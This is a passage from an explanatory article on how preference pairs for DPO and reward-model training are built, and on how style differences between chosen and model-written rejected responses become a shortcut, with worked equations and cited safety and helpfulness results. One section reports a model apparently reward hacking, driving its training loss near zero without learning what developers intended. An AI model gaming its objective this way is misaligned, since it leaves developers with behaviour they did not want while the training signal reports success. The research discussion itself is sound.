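# Style Differences Between Chosen and Model-Generated Rejected Responses in Preference Data

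## How preference pairs are made and where the rejected responses come from

Developers use preference data to train large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to favour answers that are more helpful, accurate or safe. This happens late in training, once a model can already write fluent answers. Each item in the data, called a preference pair, contains a prompt, two responses to it, and a label showing which is better. The better one is called the chosen response, and the other is the rejected response, or negative.

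In the original procedure, people compared two answers written by the same model. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, most popular preference datasets are now synthetic, with a strong model rating the answers of other models. The two answers in a pair therefore often come from different models with different writing styles. If a strong model writes every chosen response and a weak model writes every rejected one, the responses differ in correctness on some prompts and in length, wording and layout on nearly all of them. A model trained on those pairs can tell chosen from rejected responses by style alone (a style shortcut) and may learn little about correctness.

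Researchers disagree about how much the source of the rejected responses matters. Some argue that taking chosen and rejected responses from different sources teaches the model style. Others want the rejected responses to come from the model being trained. A third group finds that responses from other models work well if the gap in quality between chosen and rejected responses is right.

### What training does with a pair

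In an example preference pair, the question is "What is the capital of Australia?", the chosen response is "The capital of Australia is Canberra," and the rejected response is "The capital of Australia is Sydney." The label marks the chosen response as better but doesn't include a reason.

One use for such pairs is to train a reward model, which reads a prompt and a response and returns a score. The Bradley-Terry model turns two scores into the probability that a judge prefers one response to the other:

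$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{e^{s(a)}}{e^{s(a)} + e^{s(b)}} = \sigma\big(s(a) - s(b)\big)$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are two responses to the same prompt, and $s(a)$ and $s(b)$ are their scores. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The predicted probability depends only on the difference between the scores. The margin is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. If Canberra scores 2.0 and Sydney 0.5, the margin is 1.5 and the predicted probability that a judge prefers Canberra is 82%. Training minimises $-\log \sigma(s(c) - s(r))$, averaged over the dataset, where $c$ is the chosen response and $r$ the rejected one. This loss is 0.20 at a margin of 1.5 and 1.70 if the two scores are swapped.

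Developers can then use reinforcement learning to train a language model towards high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the separate reward model. They started from a known result: the model that best balances reward against the penalty has the form

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\; e^{s(a)/\beta}}{Z}$$

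Here $\pi^*(a)$ is the probability that this best model gives to response $a$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)$ is the probability that the starting model gives to it. Solving for the score gives $s(a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)} + \beta \log Z$. The term $Z$, which makes the probabilities add up to one, is very expensive to compute. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other in the Bradley-Terry formula. What remains is the loss for direct preference optimization, or DPO. For a single pair it is

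$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(c)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(r)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(r)}\right]\right)$$

In this formula, $\pi_\theta$ is the target model with adjustable parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(c)$ and $\pi_\theta(r)$ are the probabilities it gives to the chosen and rejected responses after the prompt. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is normally a frozen copy of the target model from before this training. $\beta$, often 0.1, sets how strongly training holds the target model near the reference. Training minimises the average of this loss over all pairs in the dataset.

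At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss on the Australian pair is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the Canberra sentence and halves that of the Sydney sentence, the loss falls to about 0.63 with $\beta$ at 0.1. Each update pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down, and pushes harder on pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order. But the loss depends only on the gap between the two logarithms, so, as Lambert points out, it can decrease even when both probabilities fall, as long as the rejected response's falls further.

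Neither loss measures whether a response is true. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens (words or pieces of words), so every token that differs between the two responses can affect the loss. In the pair above, the responses differ only in the word that states the fact. If the rejected response were "Great question! That would be Sydney!", the target model could lower the loss by making the cheerful opening less likely, without becoming any less likely to name Sydney.

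### Why developers use model-written negatives

Developers make preference pairs without labeling each one partly to save money. *Automatic Pair Construction for Contrastive Post-training* (Xu, Rosset and colleagues, 2023) estimates that having GPT-4 label a dataset of 5 million examples would cost $150,000. Human comparisons are also slow, and those in coding or mathematics require experts. *Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) adds that human labels become outdated because they were collected on responses from older, weaker models. When the rejected responses come from another model, developers can also reuse the same pairs for any number of target models, whereas responses sampled from the target model have to be generated again for each new target.

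Natural errors can also be scarce. A capable model rarely gets the capital of Australia wrong. If 2% of its answers are wrong, only about 8% of prompts will have at least one error among four samples. The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a related problem with ByteDance's model for images and text. Annotators were asked to pick one sampled response and improve it with minimal editing, partly because the samples varied too little.

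Deliberately requesting an error also gives a developer more control, because the developer knows what kind of error it is and which response contains it. In *RMBoost*, Shen, Xu and colleagues (2024) have a model write one response and then a second that is deliberately better or worse on named aspects, such as accuracy or coverage. The second response is not quite what the model would write without that instruction, but the label is wrong less often than when a model judges two finished answers. They expect the method to help when the change in the text is small compared with the reduction in labelling errors.

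### The ways of making a negative

The easiest method is to use a weaker model's answer as the rejected response. In orca_dpo_pairs, a dataset of 12,859 pairs from Intel, GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 wrote the chosen responses and Llama 2 13B chat, a smaller model from Meta, wrote the rejected ones. The pairs were labeled by which model wrote each answer, without comparing the answers themselves. The tutorial *Fine-tune Mistral-7b with Direct Preference Optimization* calls this "a smart way to bypass human feedback". Xu and colleagues did the same with GPT-4, ChatGPT and the older InstructGPT, and justified the ranking by the models' win rates on a public leaderboard. GPT-4 won 95.3% of comparisons with InstructGPT but only 83.5% with ChatGPT. If those rates carry over to the training prompts, about one in six labels is wrong when GPT-4 is paired with ChatGPT.

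The labels in orca_dpo_pairs look less reliable. The data company Argilla had GPT-4 Turbo score both responses in every pair, in shuffled order. Argilla's *Clean an existing preference dataset* reports that the rejected response scored higher in about 2,000 pairs and tied in about 4,000, so the scores confirmed little more than half of the original labels. GPT-4 models tend to favour text that resembles their own, which should have raised agreement with the original labels, so the true share of doubtful labels may be higher still.

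The method is still used. Two open models released in 2025, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, were trained on chosen responses from Qwen 3 32B and rejected responses from Qwen 3 0.6B, a model in the same family with about a fiftieth of the parameters.

Developers can also collect answers from a pool of models and let a judge rank them, rather than deciding in advance which answer wins. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) did this for *UltraFeedback*, using 63,967 instructions and 17 models, from GPT-4 and Bard down to Alpaca-7B and Pythia-12B. Four randomly drawn models answered each instruction, and GPT-4 scored the four answers together, from 1 to 5, on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. A lower-scored answer can then be the rejected response in a pair with a higher-scored one. The researchers included models of several sizes from the same series, so that the same style would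 appear at several levels of quality and readers could not infer quality from style.

A third method starts with a good answer and makes it worse. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta did this for the vision version of Llama 3. A text-only language model inserted small but significant errors into existing training answers by swapping objects, changing their attributes or spoiling a calculation. The altered answer became the rejected response and the original became the chosen one. *A Modular Approach for Clinical SLMs Driven by Synthetic Data* (2025) used a more systematic version of the method to make 130,852 pairs for medical models. GPT-4o was given a good answer and an error type drawn at random from a list of twelve, then asked for a "marginally wrong" version. The list includes factual inaccuracy and logical flaws, but also verbosity, brevity, spelling mistakes and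 "stylistic issues", so part of the style difference in that dataset is deliberate.

Even a crude edit, such as corrupting digits, can make useful rejected responses. *PORT* (2024) trained Falcon-11B on correct reasoning steps paired with rejected steps from the weaker Llama-7B, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 54.7% to 56.1%. Adding rejected steps with corrupted digits raised it to 56.6%. The paper also warns that a weak model may well produce a valid step, which training then treats as a mistake; a corrupted digit carries less of that risk.

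The Seed1.5-VL team sampled several answers per prompt and had existing models check them against the known solution. They did not insert errors into responses because, they wrote, a reward model trained on such data "tends to learn the inherent patterns between edited and original responses".

Wang and colleagues generate rejected responses without asking a model to write badly. Their model first answers an instruction normally, then writes a related but different instruction and answers that one well. For the Australian question, the altered version might be "What is the largest city in Australia?" Its answer, "The largest city in Australia is Sydney", becomes the rejected response to the original question. That answer is true and well written, and fails only because it answers a different question. They used Mixtral to write both responses for 20,582 reasoning prompts and trained a Llama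 3 model to judge answers. Its accuracy on RewardBench, a test of such judges, rose from 75.4% to 88.3% over five rounds.

The last source of rejected responses is the target model itself. In the standard DPO recipe of Rafailov and colleagues, both responses come from the reference model, and people then label them. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a recent version with an automatic judge. Each fine-tuned model wrote several candidates per prompt, gpt-oss-120b scored them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring candidates became the pair. The developers discarded pairs in which one answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. Two answers from the same model can still differ in style, and length is the easiest difference to filter.

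### When the generator gives away the label

In *DCRM*, Huang and Goyal (2025) sort preference datasets by whether the responses come from the same source and how they are labeled. They name three common types.

| Type | Responses | Label | Does the generator predict the label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SS-RM | Same source, such as two samples from the target model | A reward model's scores | No |
| DS-RM | Different sources, as in UltraFeedback | Scores from a reward model or another judge | Partly |
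| DS-Fix | Different sources, as in orca_dpo_pairs | Fixed: the stronger model always wins | Completely |

When a reward model assigns the labels, they can still correlate substantially with which model wrote each response. For their DS-RM set, Huang and Goyal took one answer each from Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B and used a reward model to choose between them. About 70% of the chosen responses came from Gemma, and about 70% of the rejected ones from Mistral. A classifier that recognised Gemma's prose and ignored the question would therefore be right about 70% of the time. For the DS-Fix version, they kept the same responses but always labelled Gemma's as chosen, so the same classifier would always be right. Argilla's relabelling changed orca_dpo_pairs from DS-Fix to DS-RM without changing the responses.

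The altered-instruction method belongs to a fourth type allowed by the two questions, in which both responses come from the same source and the label is fixed. Mixtral wrote every response, so authorship doesn't predict the label. But it wrote the two responses under different prompts, and the prompt determines the label, so any trace of the prompt in the wording could reveal the label, as an author's style can. RMBoost reduces this risk somewhat by making the second response sometimes better and sometimes worse than the first, so signs of rewriting alone don't identify the rejected response.

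### Two kinds of distribution shift

"Distribution shift" refers to two separate problems in this literature. Rafailov and colleagues use the term for the mismatch that arises when the responses in a public dataset came from a model other than the one they are training. They first fine-tune on the chosen responses to bring the reference model closer to the data. Shen and colleagues mean the difference between deliberately altered responses and ordinary ones, which can arise between the chosen and rejected responses in a pair.

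Source mismatch means that the chosen and rejected responses come from different generators (the models or people that wrote them). It doesn't depend on which model is trained on the pair. Policy mismatch means that the target model would rarely produce the responses in the pair, so the same dataset can have it for one model and not for another. In reinforcement learning, the "policy" is the model in training. A response is on-policy if it was sampled from that model at or near its current state, and off-policy otherwise.

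A pair can have source mismatch without policy mismatch. For example, a person might write "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and the target model "The capital of Australia is Sydney". The sources differ, but the target model would readily write either sentence. A pair can also have policy mismatch alone, as when one florid model writes both "Ah, Canberra, that jewel among capitals!" and "Ah, Sydney, that jewel among capitals!" Style doesn't distinguish the two answers, but a terse target model would almost never produce either. Huang and Goyal built pairs of this second kind when they trained LLaMA-2-7B on pairs with both answers from Gemma.

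Their measurements suggest that the two problems add up. They computed the gap between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses under LLaMA-2-7B, which they also use in their score for pair quality. The average gap was 32 when LLaMA wrote both responses, 92 when Gemma wrote both, 159 when Mistral wrote both, and 226 when Gemma and Mistral wrote one each. The gap is only an indirect sign of policy mismatch, because two very unlikely responses can have the same log-probability.

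Taking rejected responses from the target model's own series keeps them close to its mistakes, but can still leave a style difference between chosen and rejected responses. The *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025) describes drawing chosen responses from a pool of models and every rejected response from the TeleChat series, so a response from an outside model is always the chosen one. Preferring a TeleChat response whenever it tied for the top score reduced this imbalance, but when an outside model scores highest outright, its style still distinguishes the chosen response from the rejected one.

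## The view that mixed sources teach style instead of correctness

Researchers who worry about mixed sources argue that training strengthens whichever cue better predicts the label. When a response's source determines its label, that cue is often style, because some rejected responses are correct. The training loss is then very low, but the target model learns less about truth or safety than it would from pairs with matching styles.

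### A reward with two features

Mixed sources can teach style instead of correctness even when no pair in the data favours a wrong answer. Suppose a strong model writes the chosen responses, which are all correct. A second model rewrites each one in its own words and tries to insert an error, but fails on 40% of prompts. For the question about Australia's capital, a successful rewrite might be "Great question! That would be Sydney!" and a failed one "Great question! That would be Canberra!"

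Let $c$ be 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. Let $s$ be 1 for a response in the strong model's style and 0 for one in the second model's style. The reward is

$$\text{reward} = w_c \cdot c + w_s \cdot s$$

Both weights start at zero, and training adjusts them. Style differs by 1 in every pair. Correctness differs by 1 in 60% of pairs and by 0 in the rest. The margin is therefore $w_s + w_c$ in 60% of pairs and $w_s$ in the other 40%, and the average loss is

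$$L = -0.6 \log \sigma(w_s + w_c) - 0.4 \log \sigma(w_s)$$

Gradient descent raises each weight in proportion to how much a small increase would reduce the loss. Those gradients (with the sign flipped, so that positive means "increase") are

$$g_s = 0.6\,\sigma(-w_s - w_c) + 0.4\,\sigma(-w_s)$$

$$g_c = 0.6\,\sigma(-w_s - w_c)$$

When the weights are zero, $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5, so the gradient is 0.5 for style and 0.3 for correctness. The style gradient is larger because all the pairs contribute to it, while only 60% contribute to the correctness gradient.

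The style weight $w_s$ stays larger than the correctness weight $w_c$ throughout training. The difference between their gradients is $0.4\,\sigma(-w_s)$, which is always positive, so every step adds more to $w_s$ than to $w_c$. A wrong answer in the chosen style scores $w_s$, and a correct answer in the rejected style scores $w_c$, so "The capital of Australia is Sydney" always scores higher than "Great question! That would be Canberra!"

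The gradient for correctness also shrinks as style improves, because the logistic loss pays little attention to pairs with a large margin. Once style alone gives a margin of 5, the gradient for correctness is at most $0.6 \times \sigma(-5)$, or about 0.004, which is a seventy-fifth of its starting value. It reaches 0.004 only if $w_c$ is still zero. With small training steps $w_c$ has grown somewhat by then, and the gradient is smaller still:

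| $w_s$ | $w_c$ | Gradient for style | Gradient for correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 1.80 | 0.003 | 0.0007 |

In the last row, the loss is about 0.003, which is close to perfect. Yet under this reward, the wrong answer in the chosen style has a 96% chance of beating the correct answer in the rejected style. If both responses in every pair had matched in style, the same amount of training would have raised $w_c$ to about 5.1 instead of 1.8.

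The model does learn something about correctness, since $w_c$ is above zero. When two answers share a style, it ranks the correct one higher. A target model that ends up writing only in the chosen style could therefore become somewhat more accurate. The shortcut slows the learning of correctness, but it changes which answer the model ranks higher only when style and correctness conflict.

The example also assumes that both features are equally easy to amplify in training. If a change in $w_c$ moved the reward twice as far as the same change in the style weight, correctness would lead at first. In real text the imbalance probably favours style, because style affects many tokens in a response while a factual error may affect only one. The result also depends on how many rewrites fail to introduce an error. If every rewrite contained one, the two weights would stay equal.

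Researchers described this effect well before DPO existed. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) analyses a class in which every example has one feature and only some have a second, and calls the slower learning of the rarer feature "gradient starvation". *Gradient Starvation* (2020) shows it in a small network that sorts points on a plane into two classes. When the points were shifted slightly so that horizontal position alone separated the classes, the network ignored vertical position.

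*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) presents a more general version for DPO, with any number of "core" features that determine the preference and "spurious" features that don't. A spurious feature gains weight if it differs on average between chosen and rejected responses, or if it correlates with a core feature. Both conditions depend on how the developer builds the pairs, not on how many there are. In the two-feature example, a million pairs made the same way would give the same gradients as a thousand.

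### How consistent the style difference has to be

Real generators don't differ in style on every prompt. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, derived how well a single yes-or-no feature, such as the use of bold text, predicts the label when the same two generators write every pair:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\lvert p_c - p_r \rvert$$

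Here $p_c$ and $p_r$ are the shares of responses with that feature from the chosen and the rejected generator. If one generator uses bold text in 80% of its answers and the other in 30%, bold text alone predicts the label 75% of the time. The two-feature example is the extreme case, with shares of 1 and 0. An average over the whole dataset can also miss a feature that predicts the label within each topic. If the chosen generator uses more bold text in mathematics and less in coding, the two differences may cancel overall, but a model that recognises the topic can use both to predict the label.

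A reward model can learn a formatting cue even when the cue is absent from nearly all the training data. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) removed every pair containing lists from a set based on UltraFeedback and trained a reward model on the rest. When two answers differed only in list formatting, the model preferred the list 51% of the time. They then added a few hundred pairs, 0.7% of the data, in which the chosen response had a list and the rejected one was the same text without it. The preference for lists rose to 77.5%. Adding the same share of pairs with bold text raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%. The responses in each added pair differed only in formatting, so content could not explain why one was chosen.

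*Style over Substance* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when style and accuracy favor different responses. The dataset has 1,625 pairs of descriptions of people's emotions in video clips. Each pair contains descriptions from two of seven models, and a person chose the more accurate one. The models' win rates range from 32% to 79%, and their styles are so distinctive that a simple classifier can identify which model wrote a description 99.5% of the time. In 552 pairs, the person preferred the description from the model that usually does worse. On those pairs, judges trained on other pairs from the dataset still picked the description from the model that usually does better 63% to 80% of the time.

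That fits the prediction that style outweighs content when the two conflict, but training on these pairs may not be the main cause. Qwen2.5-Omni, an untrained judge, picked the usual winner on 64% of the same pairs. Some of the 552 human labels may also be wrong, since only one person labeled each pair.

### Corrected answers against raw ones

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran into the problem early, in *Beyond Hallucinations*, while trying to stop models from describing things that aren't in an image. Their method, HA-DPO (hallucination-aware DPO), starts with the target model's description of an image. GPT-4 compares it with detailed human annotations of the image and corrects any false sentences. In their first version, the corrected description was the chosen response and the raw description was the rejected one. For a photo of skiers, the target model wrote that one person stood at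 the top of the slope while the others skied down, and GPT-4 replaced this with a sentence about a woman smiling at the camera.

When GPT-4 corrected the descriptions, it changed their style as well as their facts. The log-likelihoods of the corrected and raw descriptions had clearly different distributions, and Zhao and colleagues attribute this difference to style, not to the errors. When they trained the target model on these pairs, its writing deteriorated until the model repeated the same word or sentence and could no longer answer questions.

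They fixed this by having GPT-4 rewrite both responses. It produced three new versions of each description and was told to keep every detail, so the false statements stayed in the rejected responses. Both responses now had GPT-4's style, their log-likelihoods overlapped, and the collapse disappeared. Zhao and colleagues measured the collapse by the share of four-word sequences in the output that were distinct, which falls when a model repeats itself. For MiniGPT-4, one of the models they trained, the share was 98.0% before training. With $\beta$ at 0.1, it fell to 25.9% after training on the original pairs, but only to 90.0% after training on the rewritten ones. With $\beta$ at 1.0, which holds the target model much closer to the reference, the figures were 91.8% and 95.4%. A high $\beta$ can prevent most of the visible damage even when the style difference remains.

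The rewriting step helps separate source mismatch from policy mismatch. Before it, the target model had written the rejected responses. Afterwards, GPT-4 had written both the chosen and rejected responses. This moved the pairs further from the target model's own writing, yet training became stable. The collapse therefore seems to have been caused by the mismatch between the chosen and rejected responses.

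The comparison measures repetition, not false statements, so it doesn't show whether the target model learned style instead of accuracy. With the rewritten pairs, MiniGPT-4's accuracy on yes-or-no questions about objects in images rose from 51% to 86%. That gain is less impressive than it looks because the untrained model had answered "yes" to nearly 99% of the questions. In the model's longer descriptions, the share of sentences with a false statement fell only from 47.3% to 44.4%.

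### Seven ways of building pairs for safety training

The most direct case for this view comes from safety training. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind *Self-Taught Evaluators*, trained six models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They fine-tuned each model on 100,000 examples, half general and half about safety, then ran DPO on preference pairs built in seven ways from 10,000 prompts in SafeRLHF, a dataset of potentially harmful requests.

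In three of the seven sets, the target model wrote the rejected response, and the chosen response came from GPT-4o, a larger open model, or the original dataset, where people had preferred it. In three others, a reward model picked the best and worst answers from a pool written by the target model alone, by six models of similar size, or by eleven models including GPT-4o. The remaining set kept the original dataset's pairs and human labels.

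To test the results, Wang and colleagues gave each trained model 100 harmful requests from a test set called AdvBench. GPT-4o scored the responses from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and a score of 5 counted as a successful attack. Lower rates are better:

| Chosen response | Rejected response | What sets the label | Llama-3.1-8B | Mean of six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-preferred answer from the dataset | Target model's answer | Source | 64% | 57% |
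| GPT-4o's answer | Target model's answer | Source | 56% | 54% |
| Larger open model's answer | Target model's answer | Source | 50% | 55% |
| Human-preferred answer from the dataset | The dataset's other answer | People | 27% | 26% |
| Best answer from six models | Worst answer from six models | Reward model | 26% | 28% |
| Best answer from eleven models | Worst answer from eleven models | Reward model | 30% | 22% |
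| Target model's best answer | Target model's worst answer | Reward model | 16% | 14% |

All six models complied with harmful requests least often when trained on self-generated pairs. Llama-3.1-8B was more than three times as likely to comply after training on chosen answers from GPT-4o, by far the most capable model involved, as after training on its own. Repeating the experiment with prompts from HH-RLHF, another safety dataset, gave a similar pattern.

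The training curves closely resemble the two-feature example. With GPT-4o's answers as the chosen responses, the loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps and stayed there. With self-generated pairs, the loss stayed fairly high and declined slowly. Wang and colleagues take the fast drop as a sign of reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the training objective without doing what the developer wanted.

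They also trained a linear classifier to tell chosen responses from rejected ones. On the GPT-4o pairs, it scored almost every chosen response near 1 and almost every rejected response near 0, but on the self-generated pairs the scores overlapped. They plotted the classifier's loss against the attack success rate for all six models and found that the safest models were trained on data with moderate separability, which they call a "sweet spot". They argue that the model relies on surface patterns if the responses are too easy to separate, and that the pairs may contain little information about safety if the responses are too hard to separate.

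However, the classifier can't distinguish surface patterns that reflect style from those that reflect substance. In safety data the right answer is often a refusal, and a linear classifier would easily detect refusal phrases such as "I can't help with that". High separability could therefore come from the difference that training is supposed to teach. The evidence for the sweet spot also comes from datasets that differ in more than separability, including in how the labels were set.

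Wang and colleagues then tried to find the surface feature responsible. They used the pairs with human-preferred answers on the chosen side, for which the attack success rate was 51% in this experiment:

- **Length.** The target model's answers were much longer than the human-preferred ones. Matching the average lengths lowered the rate only to 49%.
- **Format.** They removed list symbols, speaker labels and other stray markers. The rate rose to 60%.
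- **Relevance.** GPT-4 scored how closely each answer addressed the prompt, and they kept only pairs with equal scores. The rate was 53%.

With 100 test prompts, changes of two points could easily be due to chance. The controls may have failed because two generators differ in vocabulary, tone and sentence structure as well as in length and layout, so a model that loses one cue can use the others. Alternatively, style may not be the main cause of the unsafe behaviour. Having one model rewrite both sides, as Zhao and colleagues did, would have been a better test because it removes many cues at once.

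### Other explanations for the safety results

The three worst sets all mix sources, but they also all label answers by source, and nobody checked whether the chosen answer was safer. If GPT-4o and the target model both refuse a request, the pair differs only in style, like a pair with a failed error in the two-feature example. Using a reward model to pick the best and worst of several answers is more likely to produce pairs that really differ in safety.

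When the reward model labels every pair, the source of the responses matters much less. The average attack success rate is 14% for self-generated pairs, 28% for the six-model pool and 22% for the eleven-model pool. Moving from the target model's own answers to the largest pool adds 8 percentage points, compared with 40 for moving to GPT-4o's answers with fixed labels. Using the reward model to label the same GPT-4o and target-model answers would show how much of that 40-point increase comes from labelling. Wang and colleagues describe such a variant but omit it from their full table of safety results.

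Even the 8 points depend on the measure. By a cruder success rate in their table, based on keywords in the responses, the eleven-model pool is as safe as or safer than self-generated pairs for all six models. For Mistral-7B-v0.3, the rate is 12% with the pool and 68% with self-generated pairs. The three sets with fixed labels do worse than the pool on both measures, so that finding is better supported than the claim that a model's own answers are best.

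Two of the sets use the human-preferred answers as chosen responses, which allows a closer comparison. The average attack success rate was 26% when the rejected response was the dataset's own alternative and 57% when it was the target model's answer. The original pairs had fairly similar sources, since both answers came from related Alpaca models, and neither came from the target model. This again points to a mismatch between the chosen and rejected responses, not to distance from the target model, as the cause of the higher rate. But the labels also changed, because people had compared the two original answers but had not compared the human-preferred answer with the target model's.

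Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with 10,000 general prompts from UltraFeedback and tested the models on five standard benchmarks of knowledge and common sense. The average was 0.63 for Qwen-2.5-7B with every kind of pair, and ranged from 0.56 to 0.58 for Llama-3.1-8B. If mixed sources seriously impaired the learning of correctness, we might expect some difference between the kinds of pair. But the benchmarks may be insensitive to this training, since 10,000 pairs of any kind hardly changed the averages.

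Scores on one of the five, TruthfulQA, did change, but in the opposite direction. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, so it is the closest of the five to a test of correctness. All six models scored higher on it after training on mixed pairs, with GPT-4o's answers as the chosen responses, than after training on self-generated pairs. The gap ranged from 4 points for Llama-3.1-8B to 11 for Mistral-7B-v0.3.

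Finally, in the GPT-4o pairs, the outside model wrote the chosen responses and the target model wrote the rejected ones. Many developers instead take the rejected responses from a weaker outside model. A style shortcut could arise either way. But training the target model against its own responses may do damage that training it against another model's responses does not, and this study can't separate the two effects.

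### The same mixture arranged three ways

*AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared three arrangements of preference pairs for training Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT, an 8-billion-parameter model. Every pair contained one on-policy answer and one from a pool of outside models, so the share of on-policy answers was 50% in all three. A larger Llama model scored every answer from 0 to 9. In the mixed arrangement, either answer could be the chosen one, depending on the scores. In the second arrangement the on-policy answer was always chosen, and in the third it was always rejected.

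| Training data | ArenaHard | WildBench | LiveBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 13.8 | 12.50 | 24.3 | 16.87 |
| On-policy answers on both sides of the pairs | 34.7 | 27.98 | 25.5 | 29.39 |
| On-policy answers always chosen | 27.6 | 22.01 | 20.5 | 23.37 |
| On-policy answers always rejected | 15.9 | 12.43 | 19.3 | 15.88 |

Scores fell by 6 points when all the on-policy answers were chosen and by 13.5 when they were all rejected. He and colleagues suggest that the on-policy answers, which all come from one model, share surface patterns that reveal the label. The outside answers came from many models, so a consistent style on one side of the pair seems to be enough to reveal it.

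The individual benchmark scores support the idea of learning style at the expense of correctness more than the averages do. A language model judges the answers on ArenaHard and WildBench, so style can affect those scores, while LiveBench checks answers against known solutions. When the on-policy answers were always the chosen ones, the ArenaHard score doubled from 13.8 to 27.6 and the LiveBench score fell from 24.3 to 20.5, so the model's answers became more appealing to a judge but less often correct. With the mixed arrangement, both scores rose.

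Quality gaps may explain part of the loss. He and colleagues built the one-sided sets by pairing high-scoring answers with low-scoring ones, and they don't report matching the gaps to those in the mixed set. In a separate experiment, they found that pairs with a gap of 4 points or more scored 5.4 points lower on average than pairs with a gap of 2 or 3. An effect that large could account for most of the 6-point loss, but not the 13.5-point loss.

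The source predicts the label equally well in both directions, so a style shortcut alone doesn't explain why one is so much worse. He and colleagues attribute the collapse to DPO itself, because when every rejected response comes from the target model, training keeps lowering the probability of what that model would normally write. The target model also wrote the rejected responses in two of the other clearest failures of mixed sources, the GPT-4o pairs in *More is Less* and the pairs that made MiniGPT-4 repeat itself.

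He and colleagues also tried pairs with two on-policy answers, which remove the source cue. These scored 2.6 points lower than the mixed arrangement across six benchmarks, and pairs with two outside answers scored 1.4 points lower. Varied sources therefore seem useful for general helpfulness, as long as they don't predict the label. For safety, however, Wang and colleagues found that self-generated pairs worked best, at least by GPT-4o's scores.

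### Weakening the style cue

If a consistent style difference causes the harm, making it less consistent should help, even without better labels. Curci and colleagues tested this with small models. In their basic set-up, a larger model wrote every chosen response and a smaller one from the same family wrote every rejected response. During training, the target models ranked the chosen response higher about 27% more often on these pairs than on judge-labeled pairs from many models. But training on these pairs improved benchmark scores less, and some scores fell.

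They then drew the responses from nine models in three tiers of ability, with the higher tier always chosen. A model in the middle tier could write a chosen response in one pair and a rejected response in another, so its style no longer indicated the label. The average benchmark gain rose from 0.55 to 1.45 points for Qwen2-1.5B and from 0.82 to 2.00 for Gemma2-2B. It rose slightly for a third model and fell slightly for a fourth. All four gains stayed well below those with a judge's labels, so varying the sources made up only part of the difference.

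Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, cancelled the style gradient instead. They were teaching models new facts, with a reference answer as the chosen response and the target model's own answer as the rejected one. On AToKE, a test of facts that change over time, a judge found a factual error in only 15% of the rejected responses, compared with 60% in the two-feature example. Ordinary DPO lowered accuracy on the test from 0.885 to 0.738.

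Yamamoto and Kawahara's method swaps chosen and rejected in the pairs that differ only in style, and weights those pairs to offset the effect of the other pairs on style. In the two-feature example, the 40% of pairs without an error would get a weight of 1.5. The initial gradient for style would then be $0.6 \times 0.5 - 0.4 \times 1.5 \times 0.5 = 0$, while the gradient for correctness would stay at 0.3. Accuracy on AToKE rose to 0.982 with this method, though they ran that experiment only once.

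Swapping the labels also stops DPO from making true answers less likely, which might explain the gain without style. A second experiment, on questions about long stories, helps separate these two explanations. The model answered 56.2% of the questions correctly before preference training. Yamamoto and Kawahara dropped most of the pairs whose rejected answer was right, so that DPO mostly made real errors less likely, and accuracy reached at most 56.5%. Correcting for length alone gave 57.3%, and cancelling the whole style gradient gave 59.2%. Results varied by about 1.75 points between runs, so the differences are suggestive at best. They do fit the two-feature model, in which removing the pairs without an error makes style as strong a cue as correctness instead of a stronger one.

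## The view that negatives should come from the model being trained

Removing the style difference between two responses doesn't guarantee that the target model will learn anything useful from the pair. If the model would never write the rejected response, making that response less likely doesn't correct any of the model's errors. Some researchers therefore want the rejected responses to be the target model's own mistakes.

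Later studies usually trace this claim to *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024). The paper found that sampling from the model being trained helps most when the model rarely gives the best answers, and matters little when it already gives them often. Other researchers have since also argued that lowering the probability of an answer the model never gives can make its other answers worse.

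### What happens to the other answers

Suppose a small model, asked for Australia's capital, answers Sydney with probability 0.70, Canberra with 0.20, Melbourne with 0.099 and Auckland with 0.001. A developer uses another model's answer, Auckland, as the rejected response.

The small model computes a raw score, or logit, for each answer. The softmax function turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities that add up to one:

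$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A gradient step of size $\eta$ that makes the rejected answer $r$ less likely changes the logits by

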